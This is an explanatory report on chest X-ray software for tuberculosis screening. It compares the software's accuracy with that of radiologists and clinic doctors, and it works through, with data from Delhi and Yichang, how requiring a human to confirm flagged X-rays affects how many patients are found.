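# Human oversight of tuberculosis screening software that reads X-rays better than its overseers

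## How does tuberculosis screening with X-ray software work, and where does a person come in?

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. It is curable, but no other single infectious agent kills more people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025 and 1.1 million died, with 88% of new cases in 30 countries, as 王 (2026) reported in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*. One difficulty is finding the people who are ill. Of the roughly 10 million who developed the disease in 2019, health services diagnosed and registered only 7.1 million, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide for health programmes.

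Many tuberculosis programmes now screen people with chest X-rays and use software to read the images. The software, usually called computer-aided detection (CAD), gives each X-ray a score for how likely tuberculosis is. In some clinics, the score alone determines who gets a laboratory test. In others, a clinician or radiologist also reads the image and may overrule the software, even where the software detects more tuberculosis cases than that clinician does. What this human review can add depends on the stage at which it happens.

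### Why X-rays, and why so few people to read them

The cheapest way to screen for tuberculosis is to ask people whether they cough, but this misses about half of patients. WHO's 2021 handbook on screening reports that only 51% have any cough. Asking about fever, night sweats and weight loss as well raises the share detected to 71%, but more than a third of people without the disease also report at least one of the four symptoms. Chest X-rays are more accurate. Readers who look for signs suggestive of tuberculosis identify 85% of patients and wrongly flag only 4% of people without the disease. These figures come mostly from surveys of the general population in countries with a lot of tuberculosis, and WHO warns that the tools may be less accurate among the sicker people who come to clinics.

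X-rays matter most for patients who feel well. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has run in a crowded district of Manila since 2022. More than 60% of the people with confirmed tuberculosis there reported no symptoms.

A person or software still has to read the images. USAID IDDS Project's *Ultra Portable X Ray and CAD Curriculum* (2022), a training course, lists the shortage of trained readers among the main obstacles to using X-rays. The readers are usually radiologists, and poorer countries have few of them. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, general practitioners with no particular training in radiology often read the images instead. Readers also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same film.

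### From the X-ray to the treatment

A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, using a portable, battery-powered machine in remote places. Software on a laptop or a distant server analyses the image with a neural network, a program trained on a large collection of earlier examples. The software gives the image a score, typically between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, and many products also mark the suspicious area. A score of 60 means only that the image looks more like tuberculosis than one scoring 50, not that there is a 60% chance of tuberculosis.

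To turn the score into a decision, the programme sets a threshold, and the software flags any X-ray that scores at or above it as suggesting tuberculosis. Lowering the threshold catches more people with tuberculosis but also sends more healthy people for tests, so the choice depends on the programme's goals and budget.

A person whose X-ray is flagged still needs a confirmatory test, because other lung conditions and the scars of an old infection can also look like tuberculosis. The person coughs up sputum for the test, which is usually a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material, or a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. Those who test positive start treatment.

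People drop out at every step, so WHO tells programmes in its handbook to count how many people they screen, how many screen positive, how many of those get a test, how many tests find disease, and how many patients start and finish treatment. Even with excellent software, a clinic cannot cure patients if it has no cartridges to test them.

### What a flag is worth

The same software is used for two different tasks, screening and triage. In screening, a health team examines people who have not come for help, many of whom feel fine. In triage, staff sort people who already have symptoms or other signs of the disease, mostly at a clinic, to decide who needs a confirmatory test. According to WHO's evidence summary, typically under 5% of people in screening and 10–20% of those in triage have tuberculosis.

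The difference changes what a flag means, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a screening camp X-rays 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have tuberculosis | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Do not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader or test marks as positive, which here is 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it marks as negative, which is 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of people marked positive who have the disease. Here it is 18 of 116, or about 16%, so most positive results in this camp are false alarms even though the software classifies 90% of people correctly.

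Now take the same software to a hospital where 150 of every 1,000 people with symptoms have tuberculosis. It flags 135 of them, plus 85 of the 850 who do not have it, and the positive predictive value jumps to 61%. Nothing about the software has changed. (In practice sensitivity and specificity shift somewhat too, because screening tends to meet the disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see.)

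### What WHO recommends

In March 2021 WHO recommended that such programs "may be used in place of human readers" for both screening and triage, among people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, which Scott (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*, takes to mean that it is not mandatory, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its expert panel had reviewed three products and judged them about as accurate as human readers. The recommendation covers other brands only if they perform no worse than those three in an outside evaluation.

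It also covers only frontal digital X-rays and only tuberculosis of the lungs. WHO told programmes to keep some human readers for children under 15 and for abnormal images that suggest a different disease, since the score concerns only tuberculosis.

Later guidelines repeated the recommendation, including one on children and adolescents in 2022 and one on tuberculosis alongside other illnesses in 2024. The second edition of the 2024 guideline, from WHO (2025), lists the recommendation as "maintained".

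The market had changed by then. Min and colleagues counted more than 20 products in early 2025 and suspected that many buyers did not know how much the products differed. WHO had invited manufacturers in 2024 to submit their software for testing. The diagnostics foundation FIND ran the products on its own validation platform, and a WHO advisory group met in January 2025 to judge the results. Six products met the standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a patient group's repost of the announcement. WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), assesses screening in the community and in health facilities separately. The statement gave buyers a list of products that had passed. It did not change the age limit, and people who screen positive still need a confirmatory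 test before treatment.

Whether a person should check the software remains unsettled. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, a technical specification for manufacturers, covers only products meant to replace a human reader. Stop TB Partnership describes the idea of AI as a replacement for health workers as "rather simplistic" and wants a physician to review all the clinical evidence before any diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field, calls for human oversight "at key decision points". Replacing the human reader is compatible with this oversight if a person comes in after the confirmatory test, but not if a person must review flagged X-rays before the test.

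Programmes use the software under very different conditions. In Manila, a project with physicians on hand had used it to help screen over 20,000 people by early 2025, about 100 a day. *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* describes 2022 camps for remote communities in north-east Nigeria, staffed by a mobile team of a registration officer, data entry staff, a radiographer and a coordination officer. At a sub-county hospital in western Kenya, health workers use a portable machine with built-in software to spot possible cases within minutes, according to PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays*. Donors have paid for much of the expansion, and a portable X-ray machine with accessories, software and an extended warranty costs up to $100,000. Min and colleagues report seeing software in several countries that staff used wrongly or not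 at all.

### Four ways to combine software and a reader

WHO's handbook lists four arrangements, which differ in how much reading they leave to people and in which of the software's mistakes a person can correct.

One is software-first reading, in which the software reads every X-ray and a person reads only those it flags and makes the final decision. In the invented camp, this means the person reads 116 images instead of 1,000. An override is any human decision that departs from the software's result. The only kind possible here is a dismissal, in which the reader decides that a flagged person does not need a confirmatory test. A dismissal avoids an unnecessary test if the person is healthy, but misses a patient if the person has tuberculosis. The reader never sees the X-rays of the two patients the software missed, so the software and reader together cannot find more patients than the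 software alone, however skilled the reader is.

A programme can partly address this by also giving the reader a sample of the X-rays that the software passed as normal; WHO uses 10% as an example. In the invented camp, that means about 88 of the 884 unflagged images, with a roughly one in five chance of including at least one of the two missed patients. The reader would still have to recognise the disease. This is a poor way to find patients, but over many months it might reveal a problem, such as the software scoring images from a new X-ray machine too low.

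The software can also replace the human reader, so that everyone it flags goes straight to a confirmatory test. People still take the X-rays, collect the sputum and treat the patients, but nobody reviews the software's reading.

In parallel reading, the software and a person both read every X-ray, and either can refer someone for a test. The person can add referrals but cannot cancel the software's. Together they will find at least as many patients as the software alone, but they will also send more people for tests. Parallel reading saves no reading time, so it is poorly suited to a clinic that bought the software because it had no readers.

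### Delhi, and the patients nobody can count

A recent programme in the slums of Delhi seems to have sent people flagged by the software for a sputum test without a human reading their X-rays first. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) mentions no human reader between the two steps. It draws on a paper that health officials and their partners published in the *Indian Journal of Tuberculosis* in August 2026. The programme covered 349 slum clusters with about 1.83 million inhabitants. The Union, an international lung-health organisation that helped run it, says the project deployed 21 handheld X-ray devices. Between July 2025 and March 2026, teams held 3,566 camps in schools, community halls and similar places, and invited everyone aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms.

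They X-rayed 168,568 people, about 47 per camp. Software from the Indian company Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them, or 10.9%. Of those, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877.

That is 5.2% of the people tested. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* reports a much higher share from three public health facilities in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, where staff diagnosed tuberculosis in 162 of 363 flagged patients, or 44.6%. Most of the gap could come from differences in who was screened, since the Chhattisgarh patients were already at a health facility and had some reason to be X-rayed. The Chhattisgarh count also includes diagnoses that doctors made without laboratory proof.

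The software's sensitivity can't be calculated from the Delhi figures. The programme offered sputum tests to people the software had flagged, and the other 150,191 apparently went home without one. Some of them may have had tuberculosis, and the published figures fit rates from one in 10,000 to three in 1,000 equally well. At one in 10,000, the programme would have missed about 15 patients, and the software would have found 98% of the cases among the people it screened. At one in 1,000, the programme would have missed about 150 patients, and the software would have found 85% of cases. At three in 1,000, the software would have found 66%.

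This problem is called partial verification. Only some of the people screened get the confirmatory test, so missed cases go uncounted. This distorts specificity much less than sensitivity. Nearly everyone in the slums is free of the disease, so a few hundred hidden patients hardly change the number of healthy people, and the software's specificity in Delhi is about 90% under any of these assumptions. Two smaller gaps also leave cases uncounted. Another 1,511 people were flagged but never completed the test, and at the rate among those tested, about 79 of them would have been ill. The molecular test also misses some patients, especially those who cannot cough up enough sputum.

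A programme could close most of the gap by testing a random sample of the people the software did not flag, but this is expensive. If one in 1,000 of them is ill, it takes about 1,000 tests to find one missed patient, and few programmes have that many cartridges to spare.

Partial verification also makes any person who reads after the software look better than they are. Suppose a reader in the invented camp reviews the 116 flagged X-rays and dismisses 49 of the 98 healthy people, along with 4 of the 18 who have tuberculosis. The laboratory tests 63 people instead of 116 and confirms 14 cases, so the share of positive tests rises from 16% to 22%. The reader appears to have made screening more efficient in the programme's records. The four patients sent home do not appear in those records unless they come back sicker or a researcher arranges to test the people the reader dismissed.

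## Is the software more accurate than the people who check it?

Whether the software is more accurate depends on the product and on who else is reading the X-rays. The best products are about as accurate as radiologists with long experience of tuberculosis, and in some studies more accurate. They find far more tuberculosis patients than radiologists at small Chinese clinics, but also raise more false alarms. There is less evidence on ordinary clinic doctors, and very little on clinical officers, the non-physician clinicians who run many African clinics.

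### Twelve products and two clinicians

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021), an early broad test from Viet Nam, used X-rays of 1,032 people from a mobile screening programme. All had an Xpert result, and 133 were positive. Two tuberculosis clinicians, one expert and one with intermediate experience, read the images without knowing the results.

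The expert marked 647 X-rays as abnormal and caught 127 of the 133 patients, a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 42.2%. The intermediate reader marked 495 and caught 109, a sensitivity of 82.0% and a specificity of 57.1%. The expert therefore missed 18 fewer patients but would have sent 134 more healthy people for a test.

For each product, the team then chose the threshold at which it found as many patients as each human reader had, and counted the false alarms. Six of the 12 products matched the expert, with specificities between 38.7% and 48.7%, and none did significantly better. Three did significantly better than the intermediate reader: Qure.ai's qXR, Delft Imaging's CAD4TB and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR. To find the same 109 patients, qXR raised 307 false alarms and the intermediate reader raised 386.

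Five products did worse than both clinicians, and one of them did no better than chance. A clinic that bought any of the five in 2021 would have had good reason to let a person overrule it.

WHO's expert panel had drawn on similar comparisons for its 2021 recommendation. In those comparisons, each of three products was set to 90% sensitivity and its specificity was compared with that of human readers. The panel could not pool the results because of methodological problems, so it used ranges, which largely overlapped for software and readers. The panel also suspected that the software would compare better in many clinics, where the general practitioners who read X-rays are probably less skilled than the readers in these evaluations.

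*Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies that informed the guideline, used X-rays of migrants bound for the United States, 1,769 of whom had sputum results. At about 90% sensitivity, the products' specificity ranged from 23.0% for CAD4TB to 54.5% for Lunit. The expert radiologists had a much higher sensitivity, 98.3%, but a specificity of only 13.7%. At that same sensitivity, Lunit's specificity was 15.8%, qXR's 12.0% and CAD4TB's 6.5%.

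### How to compare a reader with a score

A reader says yes or no to each X-ray, which yields one sensitivity and one specificity. Software gives a score, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen. Someone can usually make the software look good or bad at finding patients by choosing the threshold. A fair comparison matches the software to the readers on one measure and compares them on the other, as Codlin and colleagues did.

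*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five community screening projects in South Africa and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not, according to Xpert and sputum culture. It evaluated version 7 of the CAD4TB software, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100. The software's developers had no part in the study. Expert readers had looked at the same X-rays for signs of active tuberculosis.

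| | Patients found (of 501) | False alarms (of 938) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 354 | 342 | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Software, threshold 50 | 311 | 97 | 62.1% | 89.7% |
| Software, threshold 17 | 402 | 332 | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| Software, threshold 5 | 453 | 517 | 90.4% | 44.9% |

At the developer's threshold of 50, the software found 43 fewer patients than the experts but also raised far fewer false alarms. At a threshold of 5, it found 99 more patients than the experts but raised far more false alarms. We can't tell from these results whether the software or the experts read X-rays more accurately.

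The threshold 17 row gives the best comparison because the software's specificity there is almost the same as the experts'. At that threshold, the software found 48 more patients than the experts and raised ten fewer false alarms, so it was better on both counts. If 10,000 people were screened and 1% of them had tuberculosis, the software would find about ten more patients and lead to about 100 fewer unnecessary tests.

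Expert readers can also adjust their trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but only coarsely. The same study also counted as positive every X-ray on which the experts saw any abnormality, whether or not it looked like active tuberculosis. By that looser standard, they found 429 patients with tuberculosis and raised 471 false alarms. The software at threshold 10 found 428 and raised 431. The software was still more accurate, but by much less, so part of the experts' worse performance in the table comes from the question they were answering.

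### Against experienced radiologists

Google's researchers and a Zambian research centre tested Google's own software in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024). They enrolled adults at three health facilities in Lusaka who had symptoms, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had just learned that they had HIV. Everyone gave sputum for Xpert and culture, whatever their X-ray looked like. Of the 1,827 people with a clear result, 192 had tuberculosis.

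Ten radiologists in India, with six to 12 years of experience, read the images after being told to miss as few patients as possible. They averaged 76% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The team fixed the software's two thresholds in advance, using a pilot with 493 other patients. One threshold gave 78% sensitivity and 82% specificity, and the other gave 87% and 70%. At equal specificity, the software's sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points higher than the radiologists', which is close to a tie.

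Individual radiologists differed from that average. The most sensitive of the ten caught 84% of tuberculosis patients at 68% specificity, and the software did slightly better on both measures at its lower threshold. A radiologist working in Lusaka might have done better, because the ten had no clinical information and were reading X-rays from a population they may not have known well, while the software's thresholds came from a local pilot.

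Two radiologists can disagree widely about the same X-rays. EMJ's *Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Matches Radiologists* summarises a smaller pilot study from 2026, in which Desita, Tadesse and colleagues gave 498 X-rays to two experienced Ethiopian radiologists and to software. The X-rays were of people with symptoms, from Ethiopia and Guinea-Bissau. One radiologist marked 50 as tuberculosis, the other marked 99, and the software marked 81. Each radiologist agreed with the software somewhat more often than with the other radiologist.

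Measured against Xpert, the software and the second radiologist had the same sensitivity, 76.5%, but the software had higher specificity, 85.9% compared with 82.3%. The first radiologist was stricter, with 64.7% sensitivity and 91.9% specificity, and can't be ranked against the software without a matched threshold. The sensitivities are consistent with a very small sample of 17 confirmed patients, of whom the first radiologist found 11 and the software and the second radiologist each found 13.

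Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* that the best products now outperform radiologists. The South African figures support this, but the Zambian figures suggest that the two perform about equally. None of these studies showed experienced radiologists clearly outperforming the best software at a matched setting, and a clinic would want that evidence before letting radiologists routinely overrule the software.

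### Against local radiologists and clinic doctors

The gap looks much wider in ordinary clinics. *Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in Henan, China. Local radiologists and the Chinese product JF CXR-1 read every X-ray separately, and a panel of three specialists decided the cases where the radiologists and the software disagreed. By this measure, 76 people had X-rays showing active tuberculosis. The local radiologists had recognised 25 of them (32.9%) and the software 70 (92.1%).

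In a second Chinese study, *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, software also detected more cases than radiologists did. Of 273 patients in the Yichang area with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the software flagged 229, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70.

However, the Henan comparison did not match the readers on specificity, which was 99.3% for the radiologists and 94.5% for the software. The radiologists called active tuberculosis on only 51 X-rays, and the panel rejected 26 of those calls. The software called it on 268, and the panel rejected 198. Cao and colleagues do not give the software's sensitivity at a threshold where it would flag as few X-rays as the radiologists did, so some of the 59-point gap may come from the radiologists' reluctance to write "tuberculosis" on a report rather than a failure to see it. The patient goes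 home untested either way, but the remedies differ. A clinic can tell reluctant readers to report tuberculosis when they are less certain, whereas readers who cannot see the disease need training.

Doctors in Viet Nam's district clinics also marked fewer X-rays as suggesting tuberculosis than the software did. The doctors marked 8–11%, depending on the quarter, and the software marked 13–16%, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*.

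At the wrong threshold, the software can find fewer patients than a non-specialist. Esmail and colleagues gave PET–CT scans, which are far more sensitive than X-rays, to 250 adults in Cape Town who felt well but lived with a tuberculosis patient. In 29 of them, the scan looked like active tuberculosis. A medical officer reading the ordinary X-rays picked out 16 of the 29. CAD4TB's median score for the 29 was 41.7, so at the commonly used threshold of 50 it flagged fewer than half of them. qXR also flagged fewer than half at its maker's recommended threshold, whereas Lunit's software flagged more than half. These results don't show that the medical officer reads X-rays better than the software, because the officer also marked 21 people whose scans did not look like active disease, and nobody compared the officer and the software at the same rate of false alarms.

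None of these studies included clinical officers. If the best software is as accurate as an expert, it should be more accurate than someone with a few weeks of X-ray training. WHO's panel reasoned similarly about general practitioners. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't show how much more accurate the software is.

### What counts as a correct answer

These studies use different standards for a correct reading. Some check readings against sputum tests, which test whether the person has tuberculosis, while others check them against an expert panel's judgment of whether the X-ray looks like tuberculosis. The second is easier for a reader of X-rays to get right.

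The measured specificity of JF CXR-1 has varied widely between studies that used different reference standards. Version 3 had a specificity of 94.5% in Henan, where it was compared with the expert panel. In Viet Nam, Codlin and colleagues tested the same version against Xpert and found a specificity of 41.0% at a sensitivity of 95.5%. An earlier Chinese hospital study, *A prospective multicenter clinical research study validating the effectiveness and safety*, also used radiologists' readings as the standard, and Cao and colleagues report that it measured a specificity of 91.2%. The choice of standard can't explain the whole difference. A third of the people in the Viet Nam sample had had tuberculosis before, compared with under 2% in Henan, and old scars cause many false alarms.

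Gelaw and colleagues avoided that problem by judging the software against both sputum tests and radiologists' opinions, on overlapping sets of the migrants' X-rays. They measured accuracy across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Against sputum tests, Lunit had the highest AUC, at 0.85, and CAD4TB had the lowest, at 0.71. Against the radiologists' opinions, CAD4TB's AUC was 0.87, level with Lunit's. One possible explanation they give is that CAD4TB had learned to agree with radiologists, including about old, healed disease.

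Expert opinion is also a weak standard because experts disagree. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, six specially certified readers judged whether X-rays were consistent with tuberculosis. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Henan panel saw only the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist had disagreed, so a patient whom both had missed counted as healthy. The true sensitivity of both the software and the radiologist is therefore probably lower than the published figures.

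Sputum tests are the better standard, but they also miss cases. In Cape Town, six of the 250 people had confirmed tuberculosis at the start. Xpert found it in only one of them from sputum coughed up unaided, and four could be diagnosed only through repeated cultures of sputum that staff had induced with a salt-water mist. In most programmes those four would have tested negative, and a flag on their X-rays would have counted as a false alarm.

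Partial verification, which hid missed patients in Delhi, also affects accuracy studies. The migrants in Gelaw and colleagues' study generally gave sputum only if a radiologist had found the X-ray suspicious or a doctor suspected the disease, which helps explain the experts' 98.3% sensitivity. Gelaw and colleagues argue that this affected software and radiologists to a similar extent. It probably helped the radiologists more, because a radiologist's reading helped determine who gave sputum.

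The software did not consistently do better in studies that involved its maker, though such involvement is an obvious worry. Scott and colleagues worked without the developer and found that the software clearly outperformed the human readers at a matched specificity, while Google studied its own product and found a near tie. In the 2021 comparison, nine of the 12 companies ran their own software on the images and sent back the scores, and the five products that did worse than both clinicians all came from those nine companies.

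### Where the software is weaker

The software has the most consistent trouble with people who have had tuberculosis before, because it often flags the scars the disease leaves. *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) compared one product with sputum tests in 1,890 people. The maker processed the images on its own server without seeing the test results. At a threshold that caught about 90% of patients, specificity was 45.9% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 18.9% among those who had, so the software flagged about four out of five people who had recovered. In Henan, too, it cleared only 16 of 36 people with a past episode and no active disease. Six of the seven best products in Codlin and colleagues' comparison were significantly less accurate in people with past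 tuberculosis.

HIV makes tuberculosis harder to see, because people with both infections often have unusual or even normal-looking X-rays. Scott and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it.

A weakness in the software justifies human review only if people do better on the same cases. In Zambia, Kazemzadeh and colleagues could check this, and they found that radiologists struggled with the same groups of patients as the software. The software's sensitivity at its lower threshold fell from 90% in people without HIV to 82% in people with it, while the radiologists' average fell from 83% to 66%. The radiologists' specificity also dropped substantially among people with past tuberculosis. A reader who can ask a patient about earlier treatment, or compare an old X-ray, might do better, but these radiologists had only one image per patient.

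The evidence on early disease without symptoms is mixed, but overall it suggests that the software is less accurate in these cases. Codlin and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without symptoms for any of the seven best products, but only 29 of their patients had none of the four main symptoms, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Scott and colleagues had 285 such patients and found an AUC of 0.79, against 0.85 for people with symptoms. In Somwe and colleagues' study, the software caught eight of 13 patients without symptoms and 92% of those with them.

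The patients most likely to infect others are easier to find. Scott and colleagues identified 44 who were probably infectious, for instance because they coughed out live bacteria or had cavities in their lungs. The software flagged all 44 at threshold 5 and 41 at threshold 17.

The X-ray machine can also affect accuracy. Codlin and colleagues used images from two machines, and two of the seven best products were significantly less accurate on images from one of them. The product from the Lithuanian company Oxipit had an AUC of 0.77 on one machine and 0.65 on the other. But the machines had X-rayed different people, and about 6% of those on the first had tuberculosis, compared with about 19% on the second, so the equipment may not be the whole cause. Before their study began, Gelaw and colleagues checked CAD4TB on 13 models of X-ray machine, and it failed on three. Even with those three excluded,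 it returned no valid score for 207 of 2,812 people.

All these comparisons are limited to adults and older teenagers, and most cover only tuberculosis detection, so they provide little evidence about children or other diseases, where a human reader may be more useful.

### Randomised trials

Accuracy studies mostly compare readers and software on the same images, often years after the images were taken. A randomised trial could show which of them finds more patients in a working programme, but most trials have tested something else. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, randomised adults at clinics in Malawi to different screening packages. One package included X-rays read by software, but no arm had a person read the X-rays instead. Newer work compares the software with other tests or with competing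 products. Reither (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone*, compared software alone with software followed by a blood test for inflammation, and found no advantage in adding the blood test. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) compares seven products in seven countries.

The closest thing to a direct test of the software against radiologists is a trial by FIT, the charity behind the 2021 comparison. *Evaluation of CAD based triage for CXR interpretation during TB screening* registers the trial, now complete, which covered 80 community screening events in three provinces of Viet Nam. At half of the events, chosen at random, Lunit's software helped the radiologist by picking out the normal X-rays. At the other half, an on-site radiologist worked without it. FIT chose this design because it expected programmes to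 accept software that supports a radiologist more readily than software that replaces one. The trial can show whether a radiologist does better with the software than without it, but it has no arm in which the software works alone.

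## What happens to case finding when a person must confirm the software's result?

If a person must agree with the software before anyone gets a sputum test, the programme can't find more patients than the less sensitive of the two would find alone. In two large Chinese datasets, radiologists with this veto would have blocked tests for 69% and 46% of the tuberculosis patients the software flagged. They would also have prevented thousands of tests on people without tuberculosis, which matters where tests are scarce. But a programme can save tests without a reader by raising the score at which the software flags an X-ray.

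### The arithmetic of two readers

In software-first reading, a person goes for a confirmatory test only if the software and the reader both mark the X-ray. In parallel reading, a mark from either is enough.

If the software and the person must both mark an X-ray before the patient is tested, their combined sensitivity can't exceed that of the weaker reader, because every patient they find is one the weaker reader also found. If either mark is enough, combined sensitivity can't fall below that of the stronger reader, because every patient that reader marks is still tested. Requiring agreement also can't produce more false alarms than either reader alone, while accepting either mark can't produce fewer.

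The exact result depends on whether the two miss the same patients. Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 patients and the reader finds 70. If their errors are independent, the reader is just as likely to recognise a patient the software missed as one it found. The reader then recognises 70% of the software's 90 patients, which is 63. With S for the software's sensitivity and R for the reader's, the formulas are:

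- Both must agree: S × R = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- Either is enough: 1 − (1 − S) × (1 − R) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* uses the same product and explains that independence is commonly assumed because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their test's errors relate to those of other tests.

Two readers of the same X-ray are unlikely to be independent, because a faint shadow is faint for both. The usual correction is a covariance term, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease. The term is the amount by which the share of patients both readers find exceeds S × R. It is added to the first formula and subtracted from the second. In the example it can be anything from −0.03 to 0.07, which gives these limits:

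| How the errors overlap | Found if both must agree | Found if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No patient escapes both | 60 | 100 |
| Errors are independent | 63 | 97 |
| The software finds everyone the reader finds | 70 | 90 |

When the software and the person tend to miss the same patients, letting the person veto positive results loses fewer cases, but using the person as a second opinion finds fewer extra ones. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test found nine of ten cancers and the second missed the same patient, so together they still found only nine. If their errors had been independent, the two tests would have been expected to find 99% of cancers. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) estimates a sensitivity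 of 28% when two ultrasound markers must both be positive, compared with 12% if they are assumed to be independent.

A confirming reader who is fooled by the same scars as the software removes few of its false alarms. The ideal confirmer recognises the same patients as the software but makes different mistakes about people without the disease. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that when two readers must agree, the combination works best if their scores are closely correlated among people with the disease and weakly correlated among people without it. They also found that mammography data fitted this result.

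### Thirteen thousand flags in Yichang

The Yichang study, *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, has enough data to test these rules. It covers 93,319 patients who had a chest X-ray because of symptoms at seven county hospitals and 32 township health centres between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 273 had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis within six months of the X-ray. The researchers ran JF CXR-1 on the stored images, at the maker's threshold of 0.35, and compared its flags with the radiologists' original reports. The table shows how many people each arrangement would have referred for a confirmatory test.

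| Who decides | People referred | Patients found (of 273) | Share of referrals with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 679 | 70 | 10.3% |
| Software alone, threshold 0.35 | 13,515 | 229 | 1.7% |
| Software alone, threshold 0.75 | 4,618 | 189 | 4.1% |
| Both must agree | 638 | 70 | 11.0% |
| Either is enough | 13,556 | 229 | 1.7% |

Compared with using the software alone at a threshold of 0.35, requiring a person to agree with its result avoids 12,877 referrals but misses 159 more patients with tuberculosis. That is about 81 referrals avoided for each additional case missed.

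Letting the radiologists add people to the software's referrals produces 41 more referrals but finds no more patients. If their errors had been independent of the software's, the radiologists would have caught about 11 of the 44 patients the software missed. They caught none, so Yichang matches the bottom row of the earlier table, where the software finds everyone the reader finds.

The radiologists still did much better than guessing. They had marked 31% of the flagged patients who had tuberculosis and 4% of the flagged patients who did not, so requiring their agreement raises the share of referrals with tuberculosis from 1.7% to 11.0%. But the software had also flagged 568 of the 609 people they wrongly marked.

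### Raising the threshold instead

Raising the software's threshold from 0.35 to 0.75 avoids 8,897 referrals but misses 40 more patients with tuberculosis, or about 222 referrals avoided per additional case missed. This ratio is almost three times as high as that of the radiologists' veto, but the comparison is unfair because the veto eliminates many more referrals.

Each successive cut avoids fewer referrals per case lost, because it removes people who are more likely to be ill. Among the 2,828 people who scored between 0.35 and 0.44, six had tuberculosis, so dropping that group avoids 471 referrals per case lost. Going from the 4,618 people above 0.75 to the 638 on whom the software and the human reader agreed avoids another 3,980 referrals but loses another 119 patients, or 33 referrals per case lost. Raising the software's threshold far enough to refer so few people would also lose more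 patients per referral avoided than the first cuts do.

A fair comparison would set the software's threshold so that it also marks 638 people, then check whether more than 70 of them are patients. We can't tell from the study's table of scores, which stops at 0.75. A random 638 of the 4,618 people above 0.75 would include about 26 patients, so to beat the radiologists, the software's 638 highest scores would have to include almost three times as many. They could, since tuberculosis was more common at higher scores throughout the table, but the radiologists might still find more patients at this threshold.

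Raising the threshold also takes less work than adding a veto. It requires only a change of setting, whereas a veto requires someone to read at least the 13,515 flagged images, which would take about 225 hours at one minute each.

### When the radiologist reviews only the flags

In the table above, the radiologists had read every X-ray without the software. The study also covers software-first reading, in which they would review only the 13,515 flagged images, which would cut their reading by 85.5%. Nobody carried out that review, so the number of patients they would find is unknown, but it lies between 25.6% and 83.9% of the 273.

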